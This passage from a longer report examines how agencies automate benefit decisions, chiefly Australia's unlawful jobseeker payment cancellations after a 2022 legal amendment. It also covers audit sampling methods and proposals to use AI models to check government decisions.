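An agency can still automate part of a standard. It might decide that a hospital stay covering the whole fortnight always counts as a good reason, and program the software to continue the supplement when a hospital record shows one. This would help Mara. But if the software also rejects every reason not on its list, someone whose house burned down would lose her supplement because nobody had thought of fires. It is much safer for the software to accept the listed reasons and send all others to an official.

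The director would still have discretion even if a program identified good reasons perfectly. A program can list the facts that matter to the director's choice, such as rent arrears or children in the home, but the director must decide how much weight they deserve.

The cost of programming can also influence the law. Citron cites an account from Massachusetts in which technology specialists talked officials out of benefits policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate. The code may then match the written policy exactly, because the agency dropped the hard-to-automate exception before writing the policy.

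### Language models that read the statute

A language model could skip most of these steps. If the agency gives it the Act and Mara's file, nobody has to reduce "good reason" to a field with two values. A capable model could flag that the Act requires the agency to consider her reason and that the file contains nothing about it, which would be an improvement on the word "stop".

Some agencies already make large claims for this approach. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, quotes one US state agency as saying that its system "taught itself" the state's eligibility rules. Without an accuracy test, this claim gives Mara little evidence that the system learned the rules correctly.

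In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), Bock, Molisee and colleagues gave leading models all the information needed to calculate simplified US federal tax returns. The models got fewer than a third of the returns right, and their mistakes included misusing tax tables, making arithmetic errors and misjudging eligibility. Models have improved greatly since then and can use ordinary programs for the arithmetic, so the score is a poor guide to what they can do in late 2026.

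*AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), from Georgetown University's Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute, tested AI models on food-stamp and Medicaid policy. The models could help people turn policy into code, but where the logic was complex they needed outside information and several rounds of human correction. Using models this way keeps the final program readable and repeatable, but it also keeps most of the steps at which law can get lost.

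The model did much better in Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026). They gave GPT-5 a car accident case that 61 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The outcome depended on which state's law applied. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so only about half the time. Some of the judges had a flexible standard to apply, so some departures may not have been mistakes. Still, these figures make it hard to argue that a model can't follow legal rules.

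But the case came with its facts already written out, unlike a benefits file. Mara's hospital stay appears in neither the Act nor the payroll record, so a model could apply the law perfectly to the file and still get her case wrong. The model would need that information from Mara, so the agency would have to give it a way to contact her and wait for her answer.

The model also depends on which legal texts it receives. The Act may refer to regulations, and a court may have ruled on what "good reason" means. If the agency supplies only Priya's manual and tells the model to follow it, the model will still lack the words the manual leaves out. If the agency supplies the Act as well, the model may detect the conflict, which Priya's training did not prepare her to do.

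Language models are less certain than ordinary code to give consistent answers. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested leading models on 500 difficult questions from real cases. When asked an identical question several times, the models sometimes gave different answers about which side should win, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Those models are now old, and judges might also disagree on questions this hard.

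But the difference affects how an agency finds errors. One well-chosen test case can reveal that a program lacks the good-reason test. A model might consider good reasons in 97 files out of 100 and overlook them in the other three. That would be far better for recipients as a group, but Jonas would again have to look for rare mistakes in a long queue, each with a fluent explanation of why the supplement should stop.

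## Officials and outdated software in Australia's jobseeker cancellations

On 8 April 2022 an amendment to Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act let officials choose whether to cancel a job seeker's payment. The officials' instructions and the software stayed the same, and over the next 27 months 964 people lost their payments unlawfully, each time with an official involved. The fullest account is the Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation report *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (August 2025).

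### Demerits, penalties and one changed word

Many people who receive unemployment payments in Australia must meet requirements such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since July 2018 the government has enforced these "mutual obligations" through the Targeted Compliance Framework, a scheme of demerits and penalties that runs largely on software. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia decides on financial penalties. Contracted organisations called providers help people look for work and report them when they miss a requirement.

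A job seeker starts in the Green Zone and moves to the Warning Zone with the first demerit. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether the person is capable of meeting the requirements. Those it finds capable enter the Penalty Zone, where the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment, the second costs two weeks, and the third leads to cancellation. The person must then wait four weeks and apply again. At 2025 rates, four weeks of the main payment was worth about A$1,430 to A$1,670 for most recipients, who were already living below the poverty line.

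Section 42AF(2) of the Act governs the penalties in this last zone. Previously, the Secretary of DEWR "must" reduce or cancel the payment of anyone who had persistently failed to meet requirements and had no reasonable excuse. In practice, Services Australia used this power on the Secretary's behalf. The 2022 amendment replaced "must" with "may", which gave officials a discretion. They still had to decide whether the person had a reasonable excuse, but they now also had to consider whether a penalty was an appropriate response.

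A person's excuse explains why the failure happened, but whether cancellation is appropriate can also depend on how serious the failure was and how losing the money would affect the person. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

### One cancellation, step by step

Suppose a man who has already had two penalties oversleeps and arrives five hours late for an appointment with his provider. The provider reports a failure, and the software immediately suspends his payment. An official at Services Australia then asks him what happened. If she decides he had a reasonable excuse, she records that and he keeps his payment. If she decides he didn't, she records the failure, and the software immediately cancels his payment.

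This sequence matched the Act until April 2022. After that, the Act also required someone to consider whether four weeks without income was appropriate for a man who arrived five hours late. The software did not provide for this step between the official's entry and the cancellation, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that officials did not consider the question either. A "cancel or continue" button would not have been enough on its own, because officials would also have needed to know that they had a choice.

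An official who thought cancellation too harsh could not have recorded a jobseeker's failure without triggering that penalty. She could have spared him by accepting an excuse she did not believe, much as Colorado's benefits workers entered false data to get around their system.

These officials were a gate in Baum and Laux's terms, since no cancellation could take effect until one of them had recorded a failure. They disagreed with providers quite often. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a second report that December, shows that Services Australia investigated 18,170 reported failures between April 2022 and July 2024. Officials rejected 27% of them, or about 4,900, after talking to the job seeker. Common reasons were a medical condition, confusion about the requirement and a major personal crisis.

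The officials caught thousands of errors in individual cases, but every cancellation was still unlawful because the rule being applied was wrong. Only 985 of the failures they upheld led to cancellation, so most presumably led to the loss of one or two weeks' payment. The same amendment had made those shorter penalties discretionary too, but DEWR did not pause them until March 2025. The Ombudsman's finding of unlawfulness covers only the cancellations.

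Lack of review time does not explain what happened. The 985 cancellations, which affected 964 people, averaged eight or nine a week. An extra hour of review for each would have taken 164 working days in total, or about a third of one full-time official's working time over the period.

The missing question also seems to have affected the results. DEWR later reviewed the cancellations to identify people who would have kept their payments if officials had used the discretion lawfully. By December 2025 it had recommended compensation in 651 cases, roughly two-thirds of the total. DEWR may have given people the benefit of the doubt while correcting its own mistake, so officials at the time might have been stricter. Even so, such a large share suggests that many people lost their payments because of the error.

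First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but 16% of the people using the provider-based service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or trouble with reading. An official deciding whether cancellation was appropriate would have had good reason to look at such a record.

### How two agencies missed the change

DEWR told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that it had meant the amendment "to better reflect existing practice and procedures", and so had planned no changes to them. One passage of the explanatory memorandum supported this account, but another described a broad freedom not to penalise people where a penalty was "otherwise not the appropriate response". DEWR's intention explains the mistake but does not excuse it, because officials had to apply the discretion that Parliament had enacted.

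DEWR's policy team knew that software cancelled the payments and assumed that the legal team knew this too. The legal team assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording would require. Together, the two teams knew enough to see the problem, but neither asked the other about it. DEWR later said that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

Services Australia came closer. In April 2021, about a month before the bill went to Parliament, DEWR sent the agency a draft. DEWR explained that replacing "must" with "may" would add flexibility, and said it did not want to change how processes operated at that stage. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet.

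The agencies met on 27 April. DEWR then wrote that the bill would support existing processes, and that it understood Services Australia had identified no effects on its own work. Services Australia raised no further concerns. It could not show the Ombudsman any record of how it had considered the new discretion's effect on automatic cancellation. The agencies may have answered the question at the meeting without recording the answer.

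The agencies' quality checks could not make up for this. DEWR tested its software before each release to confirm that it followed the business rules, the written instructions for what the software should do. The amendment did not lead to a new release, so DEWR did not run a test. The software would probably have passed anyway, because the agencies had not changed their procedures to include the discretion. DEWR also reviewed demerits and people's entry into the Penalty Zone, but those reviews mostly examined individual decisions rather than whether the software complied with the Act.

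Services Australia checked whether decisions had support in legislation as well as policy. But it assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so a cancellation that followed the usual steps looked correct. Its separate team for serious incidents looked for signs such as poor administration, none of which these cases would have shown.

A tester could have exposed the fault by entering the case of the man who arrived five hours late, recording that he had no reasonable excuse, and checking whether the software waited for an official to decide on the penalty. But to think of that test, someone would first have had to notice the new word in the legislation. In its guide to automated decisions, the Ombudsman tells agencies to base their tests on the legislation, repeat them whenever they modify a system, and keep monitoring the system's decisions. Continued monitoring mattered most here because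 the law had changed while the software stayed the same.

### Almost ten months from warning to pause

Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on a separate issue. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the first warning, and received the final advice in September 2024.

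If the cancellations were spread evenly over the period, about 350 of the 985 came after the lawyers' warning, and more than 100 of those came after the draft advice. Stopping the cancellations would have been cheap, at roughly A$50,000 a month in continued payments, based on DEWR's average compensation recommendation of about A$1,440.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. He was much more critical of DEWR's conduct in the months after March 2024, and concluded that it appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers. The Danish government's lawyers had set a stricter standard for the EFI debt-collection system: the agency had to act once it had good grounds for suspicion. By that standard, DEWR's case for waiting even until March looks weak.

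DEWR did not announce the pause when it began and did not brief the Ombudsman until late November 2024. In February 2025, seven months after these cancellations had stopped, Services Australia was apparently still sending letters warning people that they might lose their payments after their next failure.

After the July pause, a further 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically under section 42AM, which covers people who do not complete a "reconnection requirement" within four weeks. A reconnection requirement is a task a person must do to end a suspension. DEWR paused these cancellations on 24 September 2024. At about the same time, it found that the software had been counting the four weeks from the notice of the original failure instead of the notice of the reconnection requirement, which gave people two days too few. An official who checked only whether 28 days had passed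 on the software's count would have missed the error.

### The reviews and compensation

DEWR commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to examine the computer system between December 2024 and June 2025. Deloitte found the system increasingly unstable and could give no assurance about the integrity or appropriateness of its decisions. It also found that the system's logic did not match the framework's policy and legislative intent, and that current practices risked producing unlawful outcomes.

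The review examined whether people could trace the coded rules back to law and policy, which the earlier software tests had apparently not established. But according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025), the review covered neither Services Australia's systems nor human decision-making. It therefore could not show whether officials considered the right questions, which was one of the two problems with the 964 people's cancellations.

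DEWR had also found two programming errors that kept people in the Penalty Zone for too long and affected an estimated 1,165 job seekers. Its corrections for these errors caused a third, which led to 99 incorrect penalties for 73 people. Because a correction can introduce a new error, the agency has to test it as carefully as the original program. In March 2025 DEWR paused more types of penalty after failures that affected over 10,000 people, according to the welfare council ACOSS (2025), which called on the government to abolish the whole framework.

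A separate legal review examined whether officials and software were making decisions in line with the Act. On its information page about the framework, DEWR treats this review as finished but describes the results only in general terms, as "examples where the system is not operating in alignment with the law and policies". Its resources page lists Deloitte's final report but no legal review. Outsiders can see which penalties DEWR paused, but they have little evidence for judging whether the changes since then address everything the lawyers found.

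The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, which concentrated on fairness, raises a problem for any future use of the discretion. An official can hardly weigh someone's homelessness if it isn't in the file and the person doesn't mention it. Providers' records about job seekers were often minimal and generic. In the cases the Ombudsman examined, the result depended most on how well people could explain their circumstances to an official they had never dealt with before. Between July and September 2024, Services Australia assessed 3,820 people with providers and found 51% of them incapable of meeting their requirements, most often because they disclosed something new.

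Services Australia's cancellation letters did not help people raise such facts. The template explained only that the person had no reasonable excuse for missing a requirement, and mentioned the right to a review in small print at the end. It did not say that the official also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate.

In its first compensation process, DEWR paid at least the missing income to people whose payments it thought an official would not have cancelled. Others could send more information, sometimes about events more than three years earlier. Anyone with further losses, such as the cost of borrowing money, had to make a separate claim. The Ombudsman judged this process unfair because the agencies had caused the error and then delayed correcting it. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80.

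DEWR has since changed its approach. According to its page on the framework's reviews, it planned to use its own data to find people likely to qualify and invite them to claim, in batches from October 2026. Anyone affected by an incorrect cancellation can also apply for financial or non-financial losses without an invitation. This should reach more people, though they still have to make a claim.

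### The partial restart of October 2026

On 26 October 2026 DEWR restarted two of the penalties it had paused. It did not restart the cancellations under section 42AF(2).

| Section of the Act | Penalty | Position after 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 42AM | Cancellation for not meeting a reconnection requirement within four weeks | Resumed |
| 42AG(1)(a) | Suspension for refusing suitable work | Resumed |
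| 42AG(1)(b) | Cancellation for refusing suitable work | Paused |
| 42AF(2) | Reduction or cancellation for persistent failures | Paused |
| 42AH | Cancellation or a waiting period after leaving a job voluntarily or losing it through misconduct | Paused |

In an August 2026 statement, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, DEWR's Secretary, Simon Duggan, said he expected the remaining penalties to resume in the first quarter of 2027. He said they would stay paused until the necessary safeguards were ready, and cited a government commitment to involve humans in key parts of the process and to use discretion properly where the law requires it. The Point (2026) reports that the government has set aside A$44 million for the repairs, largely for human decision-makers who will consider individual circumstances.

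More human decision-makers would not have prevented the original error, because an official already handled every case. The official's task also has to change, so that she can record a failure without cancelling the payment and has enough information about the person to decide whether to cancel it. The Act does not list what she should consider, so DEWR will probably have to give its officials guidance, without making it a fixed rule that removes their discretion again.

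The clearest improvement to the two resumed penalties is for job seekers. Before the restart, DEWR removed all recorded failures and lifted all active suspensions in the affected programmes. Someone who now misses a requirement has five business days to give a valid reason or re-engage before the payment stops. People in the Penalty Zone previously lost their payments immediately, and the Ombudsman had recommended giving them five days. This is important because of the scale of suspensions, which ACOSS (2025) counted at one million in a single year.

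Provider staff, who apply the penalties, also have new duties. They must complete training before they can use the compliance functions, and before suspending a payment they must declare that they are satisfied the person refused work. The declaration makes explicit a judgement that staff might otherwise skip. But a hurried employee can declare a refusal without checking that it happened, just as Jonas can click "confirm" on 500 proposals.

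It is less clear what anyone must consider before a payment is cancelled under section 42AM. DEWR tells job seekers that if they do not reconnect or give a valid reason within four weeks, their payment "may be cancelled". This wording could be just a warning, or it could mean that an official has discretion. DEWR's explanation doesn't specify who decides, or whether that person can continue the payment of someone who missed the deadline without a valid reason.

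The error under section 42AF(2) was small compared with what may have gone wrong under section 42AM. In its second report, the Ombudsman mentions concerns that section 42AM cancellations had affected other job seekers, and cites a Guardian report on an analysis that put the number of people affected by illegal cancellations at more than 300,000. The Ombudsman did not investigate that figure.

The evidence that the restarted process is lawful comes mainly from DEWR. Duggan made the restart conditional on successful testing and assurance, and confirmed on 19 October that it would go ahead. DEWR says it has corrected the dates in the four-week calculation. Outsiders could easily check this correction with a few test cases. DEWR has also created a team to oversee the framework's integrity, and is testing and mapping every process that might affect a payment. This is the right kind of work, provided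 the testers base their tests on the Act rather than the business rules.

But DEWR's explanation of the restart contains no test results, error rates or independent legal opinion on the two resumed penalties. Deloitte's review cannot supply this evidence because it ended in June 2025, before DEWR announced these changes. The pause on section 42AF(2) cancellations is better evidence of caution, since it follows the Ombudsman's recommendation not to resume them until the agencies had corrected the errors. The Australian Greens' *Employment services “punishment without trial” is back* (2026) criticised the restart plan in August, though its main objection was to the penalties themselves.

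DEWR also restarted the cancellations without a safeguard that Parliament had required in 2022. The amending act that changed "must" to "may" also required the Secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, with binding rules on matters such as natural justice, human rights, freedom from bias and privacy in digital employment services, but set no deadline. DEWR drafted and consulted on a version in 2022 and 2023, then deferred it after the Robodebt inquiry so that it would fit the government's planned general rules on automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have adopted the framework and revised it later.

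The framework was to include quality assurance for the design of automated processes. The Ombudsman thought better safeguards of this kind could have reduced the risk of the 2022 error. That is plausible, but quality assurance would have helped only if someone had compared the process with the amended Act. DEWR consulted the public on a new draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses when the cancellations resumed.

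## Checking a sample of decisions, or all of them by machine

An agency that cannot review every decision carefully can examine a small sample thoroughly. If reviewers spend half a minute on each of 10,000 stops, they learn very little from about 14 reviewer-days of work. In the same time, auditors could spend an hour on each of 83 files, telephoning the recipients and reading the Act. They would correct few decisions directly, but they might discover what is wrong with the rest.

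### How large a sample has to be

Suppose an auditor draws one file at random. Let p be the share of decisions that are unlawful, and d the chance that she recognises an unlawful decision when she has one in front of her. The chance that this file leads to a finding is p × d, so the chance that it does not is 1 − pd. If she draws n files, the chance that none of them leads to a finding is (1 − pd)^n. Therefore:

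chance of finding at least one unlawful decision = 1 − (1 − pd)^n

The table shows how many files she needs for a 95% chance.

| Share of decisions that are unlawful (p) | Chance of recognising one (d) | Files needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 299 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 998 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 9 |
| 100% | 0 | No number is enough |

The formula does not include the total number of decisions. A reviewer who checks 299 files learns roughly as much about ten million decisions as about 10,000, as long as the sample is a small part of the whole.

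The auditor's skill matters much more. If a longer examination raised d from 0.3 to 0.9, she would need 332 files instead of 998. Even at three hours each, they would take no longer than 998 one-hour examinations.

The bottom two rows describe software that omits the words "without good reason", which makes every stop unlawful. Auditors who compare the files with the Act need to check only nine files, even if they notice the missing question in three files out of ten. For auditors who use Priya's manual, d is zero for this error, so they would find nothing even if they checked all 10,000 files. Services Australia's quality checks failed in this way.

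An audit that finds no unlawful decisions is therefore weak reassurance. If perfect auditors check 299 files and find nothing wrong, the agency can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its decisions are unlawful, which still allows for almost 100 in every 10,000. If auditors catch only 30% of the unlawful decisions they check (d = 0.3), the same result allows for about 330.

Estimating the share of decisions that are unlawful takes more files than finding one unlawful decision. If auditors who make no mistakes find 15 unlawful stops in 300 files, the best estimate is 5%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. If auditors recognise only half of the unlawful stops, the true share is about twice what they report. A larger sample would make the reported figure look more precise without correcting it.

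An agency can estimate d by giving the same files to two auditors who work separately. Suppose Anna finds 12 unlawful stops, Ben finds ten, and six of them are on both lists. Ben found six of Anna's 12, so his d is about 0.5. But this assumes that Anna and Ben miss unlawful stops independently of each other. If both trained with Priya's manual, they will overlook the good-reason test, and the estimates of d will be too high.

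### Choosing which files to examine

A random sample gives every decision the same chance of selection. It can reveal errors that nobody suspected, but auditors spend most of their time on correct decisions. In the earlier example, 200 of 10,000 stops are wrong, and the software flags 500 doubtful cases, including 120 of the wrong ones. Auditors who draw 300 files at random from all the stops can expect to find six wrong ones, compared with 72 if they draw all 300 from the flagged cases.

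The second method, risk-based sampling, is the better choice for an agency that wants to correct as many wrong decisions as possible. But it misses the 80 errors in unflagged cases, and the 24% error rate among flagged cases is a poor guide to the rate among the other 9,500. The results also depend on how people define risk. The court of audit of the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz) examined how tax offices sort taxpayers into risk classes. Its report, *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021), concluded that a lack of rules for this sorting had endangered equal treatment.

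A stratified sample divides the decisions into groups and draws a fixed number from each. This helps when software might treat a small group badly. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 recipients have names that officials transliterated from another alphabet, and the payroll match is wrong for half of them. A random sample of 300 would include about three of these people, too few to show a pattern. If auditors instead draw 50 files from this group and 250 from everyone else, they can expect about 25 errors among the 50, enough to make the problem clear.

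They then have to weight the results by group size. If they also find five errors in the other 250 files, the raw error rate is 30 in 300, or 10%. But the small group accounts for only about 50 errors in total, and five errors in 250 files is a 2% rate, which adds about 198 errors among the other 9,900 people. The correct estimate is about 248 errors in 10,000, or 2.5%.

### Germany's random selection of tax returns

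German tax offices select returns for review both by risk and at random. A computer filter examines every income tax return for signs that the state might lose revenue, such as a figure that differs sharply from the previous year's. If it finds none, software can issue the assessment without any official learning what the return contains. Otherwise an official receives specific prompts and generally deals only with those. The details of the filter are secret, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, a chapter in the book *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Outsiders therefore cannot check it, which makes internal checks more important.

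Since a 2016 reform, Section 88(5) of Germany's Fiscal Code has required tax authorities that use a filter to also select a sufficient number of cases at random. Officials must examine these cases comprehensively, not just the points the filter flags. The authorities must also regularly review whether the filter achieves its aims.

Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020) reports that the state selected 3% of its cases at random, then reduced this to 2% from the 2018 tax year to match other states. At more than 1.3 million assessments a year, 2% is at least 26,000 files, almost 90 times the 299 in the table.

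The sample was large enough, but the officials did not examine it properly. The auditors checked 488 randomly selected assessments from four tax offices and found faults in 293 (60%). They saw no difference in scope or depth between how officials had examined these cases and how they handled ordinary ones, where they only followed prompts. Taxpayers no longer send in most of their receipts, so a comprehensive examination should often involve asking for evidence, but officials had done so in only one case in five. They had left out even simple checks, such as the distance between home and workplace, when the figures looked doubtful.

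The 60% also includes cases in which the auditors found that officials had not clarified the facts, so it is not the share of taxpayers who received a wrong bill. The confirmed mistakes added up to more than 184,000 euros in uncollected tax and almost 9,000 euros in excess tax.

The imbalance may partly reflect what people leave out of their returns. But the filter looks for lost revenue, so it is unlikely to flag someone who forgot to claim a deduction. German law also requires tax authorities to take account of circumstances that favour the taxpayer, as Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Desk audit under German tax procedure law* (2026) explains. Thoroughly examining randomly selected returns is one of the few ways to discover how often the authorities miss such circumstances.

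The poor examinations also affected the filter, because working groups of federal and state officials rely mainly on results from the random cases when they decide whether to change its rules. If the officials examining those cases recognise only one error in five, an actual error rate of 10% looks like 2%, and the working groups may leave a bad rule in place. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz concluded that there was no assurance that the working groups were basing national decisions on reliable data.

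The auditors wanted written rules telling officials to ask for evidence, to address errors even when the amount is small, and not to accept a claim merely because it seems plausible. The state's tax office pointed to training it had introduced after most of the audited cases, and said officials were already changing more assessments.

Audit offices in Bavaria and Berlin had reported similar problems. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), a follow-up by Bavaria's supreme audit office (ORH), shows how slow progress was there. In 2022 the Bavarian finance ministry decided against special quality teams for the random cases, saying that no evidence from across the states showed they helped. The auditors replied that only North Rhine-Westphalia had such teams, so nobody could expect evidence from several states. In November 2024 the ministry reported that it had discussed the subject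 at a managers' meeting and in training. By June 2025 ORH considered its concerns largely met, although its follow-up contains no new error rate. Training is a sensible step, but only another audit could show whether officials now examine the cases properly.

### Quality control of American food stamps

Auditors do more in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American programme still widely known as food stamps. Each month the states draw random samples of cases. State reviewers investigate each household's circumstances again, normally with an interview, instead of relying on the existing file. Federal staff re-examine some of the same cases, much as Ben re-examined Anna's.

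For the 2024 fiscal year, the US Department of Agriculture put the national payment error rate for SNAP (food stamps) at 10.93%, with 9.26% in overpayments and 1.67% in underpayments. This rate is a share of the money, not of the decisions, and it covers only households that were receiving benefits. A family whose food stamps the state had wrongly stopped could appear only in SNAP's separate sample of refusals, suspensions and terminations.

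Federal re-examination did not stop states from hiding errors. After the department's inspector general reported in 2015 that state error rates were unreliable, the department published no national rate for fiscal 2015 or 2016. Wisconsin and Virginia each paid about $7 million in 2017 to settle federal claims about their error reporting.

Under a law passed in 2025, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will generally have to pay part of the benefit costs themselves from fiscal 2028. This gives states a good reason to calculate benefits accurately. It also gives them a reason to conceal mistakes or to refuse doubtful claims, since a wrongful refusal does not raise the rate.

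### Repairing the decisions outside the sample

If an agency stops 10,000 people's supplements and 100 of those stops are unlawful, auditors who examine 299 files and make no mistakes will find about three of the unlawful ones. The agency can restore those three supplements the same day, but about 97 other people will still be without theirs.

How easily the agency can find the affected cases depends on whether it can identify them from its data. If the software used gross pay instead of net pay, the agency can recalculate all 10,000 cases overnight. If the software never collected information about good reasons, searching the database will not identify people who were in hospital. The agency then has to write to everyone, or restore all the supplements and decide the cases again.

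Under German tax law, an authority can issue an assessment with a "review proviso", which allows it to cancel or amend the assessment for as long as the proviso lasts. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages note that entrepreneurs and companies usually receive their assessments in this form. A similar proviso would make it easier to restore Mara's supplement after an audit, though she would have to pay her rent without the supplement until then. It would also be hard on people with lawful awards if the agency could use the proviso to demand money back years later.

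### The argument for checking every decision by machine

A program that examined all 10,000 files could find people outside the sample. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, argues for using AI this way, starting from the limits of human attention. Courts and legislatures cannot understand most of what expert agencies do, so they check whether an agency followed the right procedure and gave reasons. Agencies make millions of decisions a year, and most never receive even this outside scrutiny.

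AI could make it practical to check every decision instead of a sample, because running another copy of a model is cheap. One system could review every decision another makes, compare different officials' results, detect shifts in outcomes over time, and refer difficult cases to people. Caputo accepts that people may prefer human oversight, but argues that the alternative to AI review is often "not human review but no review".

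A rough calculation supports him. Suppose 100 of 10,000 stops are unlawful, and an AI checker catches 60 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the lawful ones. It raises 555 alarms, 60 of them justified. Checking each alarm for half an hour would take 46 reviewer-days. An audit of 299 files at an hour each would take 50 days and find three unlawful stops instead of 60. Across Kela's 17.4 million decisions, a false alarm rate of 1% would produce about 174,000 false alarms. Handling them at ten minutes each would occupy about 22 people full time, compared with about 2,200 for reviewing every decision.

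Caputo also says his proposal would fail unless the resources needed to audit AI systems grow more slowly than the systems' complexity. Otherwise, audits will only add another layer of procedure. He expects the resources to grow more slowly, partly because checking an answer generally takes fewer resources than producing it.

That is true of a benefit calculation but much less true of Mara's case, because finding out whether she had a good reason takes the same letter and the same wait whether the agency is making the decision or checking it. Caputo counts benefits decisions among those with high volume and little discretion, which he considers the most suitable for AI. Decisions about Mara's supplement are high-volume, but the Act gives the director wide discretion.

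### When the checker shares the system's mistakes

A second check is most useful when it fails on different cases from the first. If the agency's software makes 100 unlawful stops and the checker misses one in ten at random, ten unlawful stops remain. But if the checker has the same error that caused 60 of the 100, it will approve all 60, however well it does on the others.

Such overlap is likely if the agency builds both systems from the same manual, data or language model. Caputo warns that auditors inside an agency may share the blind spots of the teams they review. The warning applies at least as strongly to two copies of one model. Running the checker several times can reduce its random mistakes but will not remove a mistake it makes every time.

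Using a different model and giving it different information would both help. The most useful instruction may be to look for missing steps as well as wrong answers. A checker given the Act could then report that nobody asked Mara for her reason, and find the same omission in the other 9,999 files.

The US Social Security Administration has for years used a program called Insight to check written disability decisions. It looks for about 30 kinds of problem, such as a conflict between a claimant's recorded limitations and the jobs the decision says she can do. This helps catch careless reasoning, but a consistent decision can still leave out a fact that nobody collected.

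### Who decides what the checker looks for

Somebody has to tell the checker what counts as lawful, including when the 14 days begin and whether a broken phone is a good reason. A capable language model can propose answers, but a guess repeated across 10,000 files works like a rule, so somebody with legal authority should approve it.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, discusses the related problem of using AI to set rules for AI companies. He draws on the American principle that a legislature must give clear guidance when it delegates power. AI could research and propose a threshold, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it. For the housing supplement, the agency's lawyers could approve a list of interpretations that cites the Act and relevant judgments, and review the list whenever either changes.

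The choice matters even more if courts give weight to the audit. In the 2026 article, Caputo proposes "deference to audit". If an agency documents, tests and monitors its AI system and obtains independent verification, a court would presume that the technical parts of its decisions are reasonable. Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed.

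This would reward agencies for testing, which many now have little reason to do. But an agency could test its software thoroughly against the wrong rule. The proposal limits that danger by confining the presumption to technical matters, and American courts now decide for themselves what a statute means. Whether "without good reason" belongs in the code is a legal question, so the audit should not protect the agency there, though it would still look impressive to a claimant without a lawyer.

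Caputo would supplement agencies' audits of themselves with external government auditors, such as the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and a central body for the systems with the greatest effects. If the external auditors read the statute themselves, they are much more likely to notice an omission than a team that wrote the manual.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which software would test each act of an AI agent against the legislation and judgments in force at that moment. A check before the act could hold back a letter to Mara, whereas an audit normally comes after she has lost the money. Keeping the system's law current would also address the kind of failure that occurred in Australia, though somebody would still have to translate each amendment into a form the software can apply.

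### Who acts on the alarms

In the example with 555 alarms, about one in nine is justified. That is much better for a reviewer than Jonas's queue, where one file in 100 was wrong. But a reviewer who has just dismissed eight false alarms may not read the ninth carefully. Managers short of staff may also raise the alarm threshold, which shortens the queue but lets more unlawful stops through.

Caputo suggests checking the reviewers as well, by auditing their responses at random and watching for people who approve results faster than they could read them. Approval and override rates need careful interpretation, as the Polish and Spanish figures showed.

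Alarms that appear on almost every file need a different response. If the checker flags 10,000 files because nobody asked about good reasons, the agency has one fault to correct, and sending the files to Jonas one at a time would waste his time. The report should go to someone who can change the code and hold back the next run, because otherwise the agency will keep making the unlawful decisions it has detected.

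Courts face a similar problem once the decisions have been made. Caputo notes that cancelling every decision a faulty system has made could leave millions of people waiting, including many whom the fault never affected. He generally favours sending the matter back to the agency while the decisions stay in force, but accepts that cancelling them may be necessary if the system has systematically refused benefits to people entitled to them. The exception fits Mara's case well, because leaving the stops in force would make the people who lost money wait for the agency to fix its own mistake.

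### Testing the checker

There is little direct evidence that AI auditing of this kind works. Caputo reports that US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". These figures do not measure how well AI detects unlawful decisions. He calls the idea that AI could restore substantive review speculative, and says AI overseers may introduce their own errors and biases. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation as an open question.

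The German filter, an older and simpler form of machine checking, has examined tax returns nationwide for years. Germany still requires people to check a sample of returns as well, which is sensible because reviewing only the flagged cases would not reveal what the filter misses.

An agency with an AI checker needs the same kind of sample. In the example, the checker passes 9,445 stops, of which 40 (about 0.4%) are unlawful. Auditors who made no mistakes would need to review 706 of these files for a 95% chance of finding even one unlawful stop. A better checker would miss fewer errors, so the auditors would need a larger sample for the same chance of finding one.

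## Appeals and complaints as a check on unlawful decisions

Auditors can read every file the agency holds without learning that Mara spent the whole fortnight in hospital. On appeal, she can explain this to someone outside the agency, who can also decide what the Act means.

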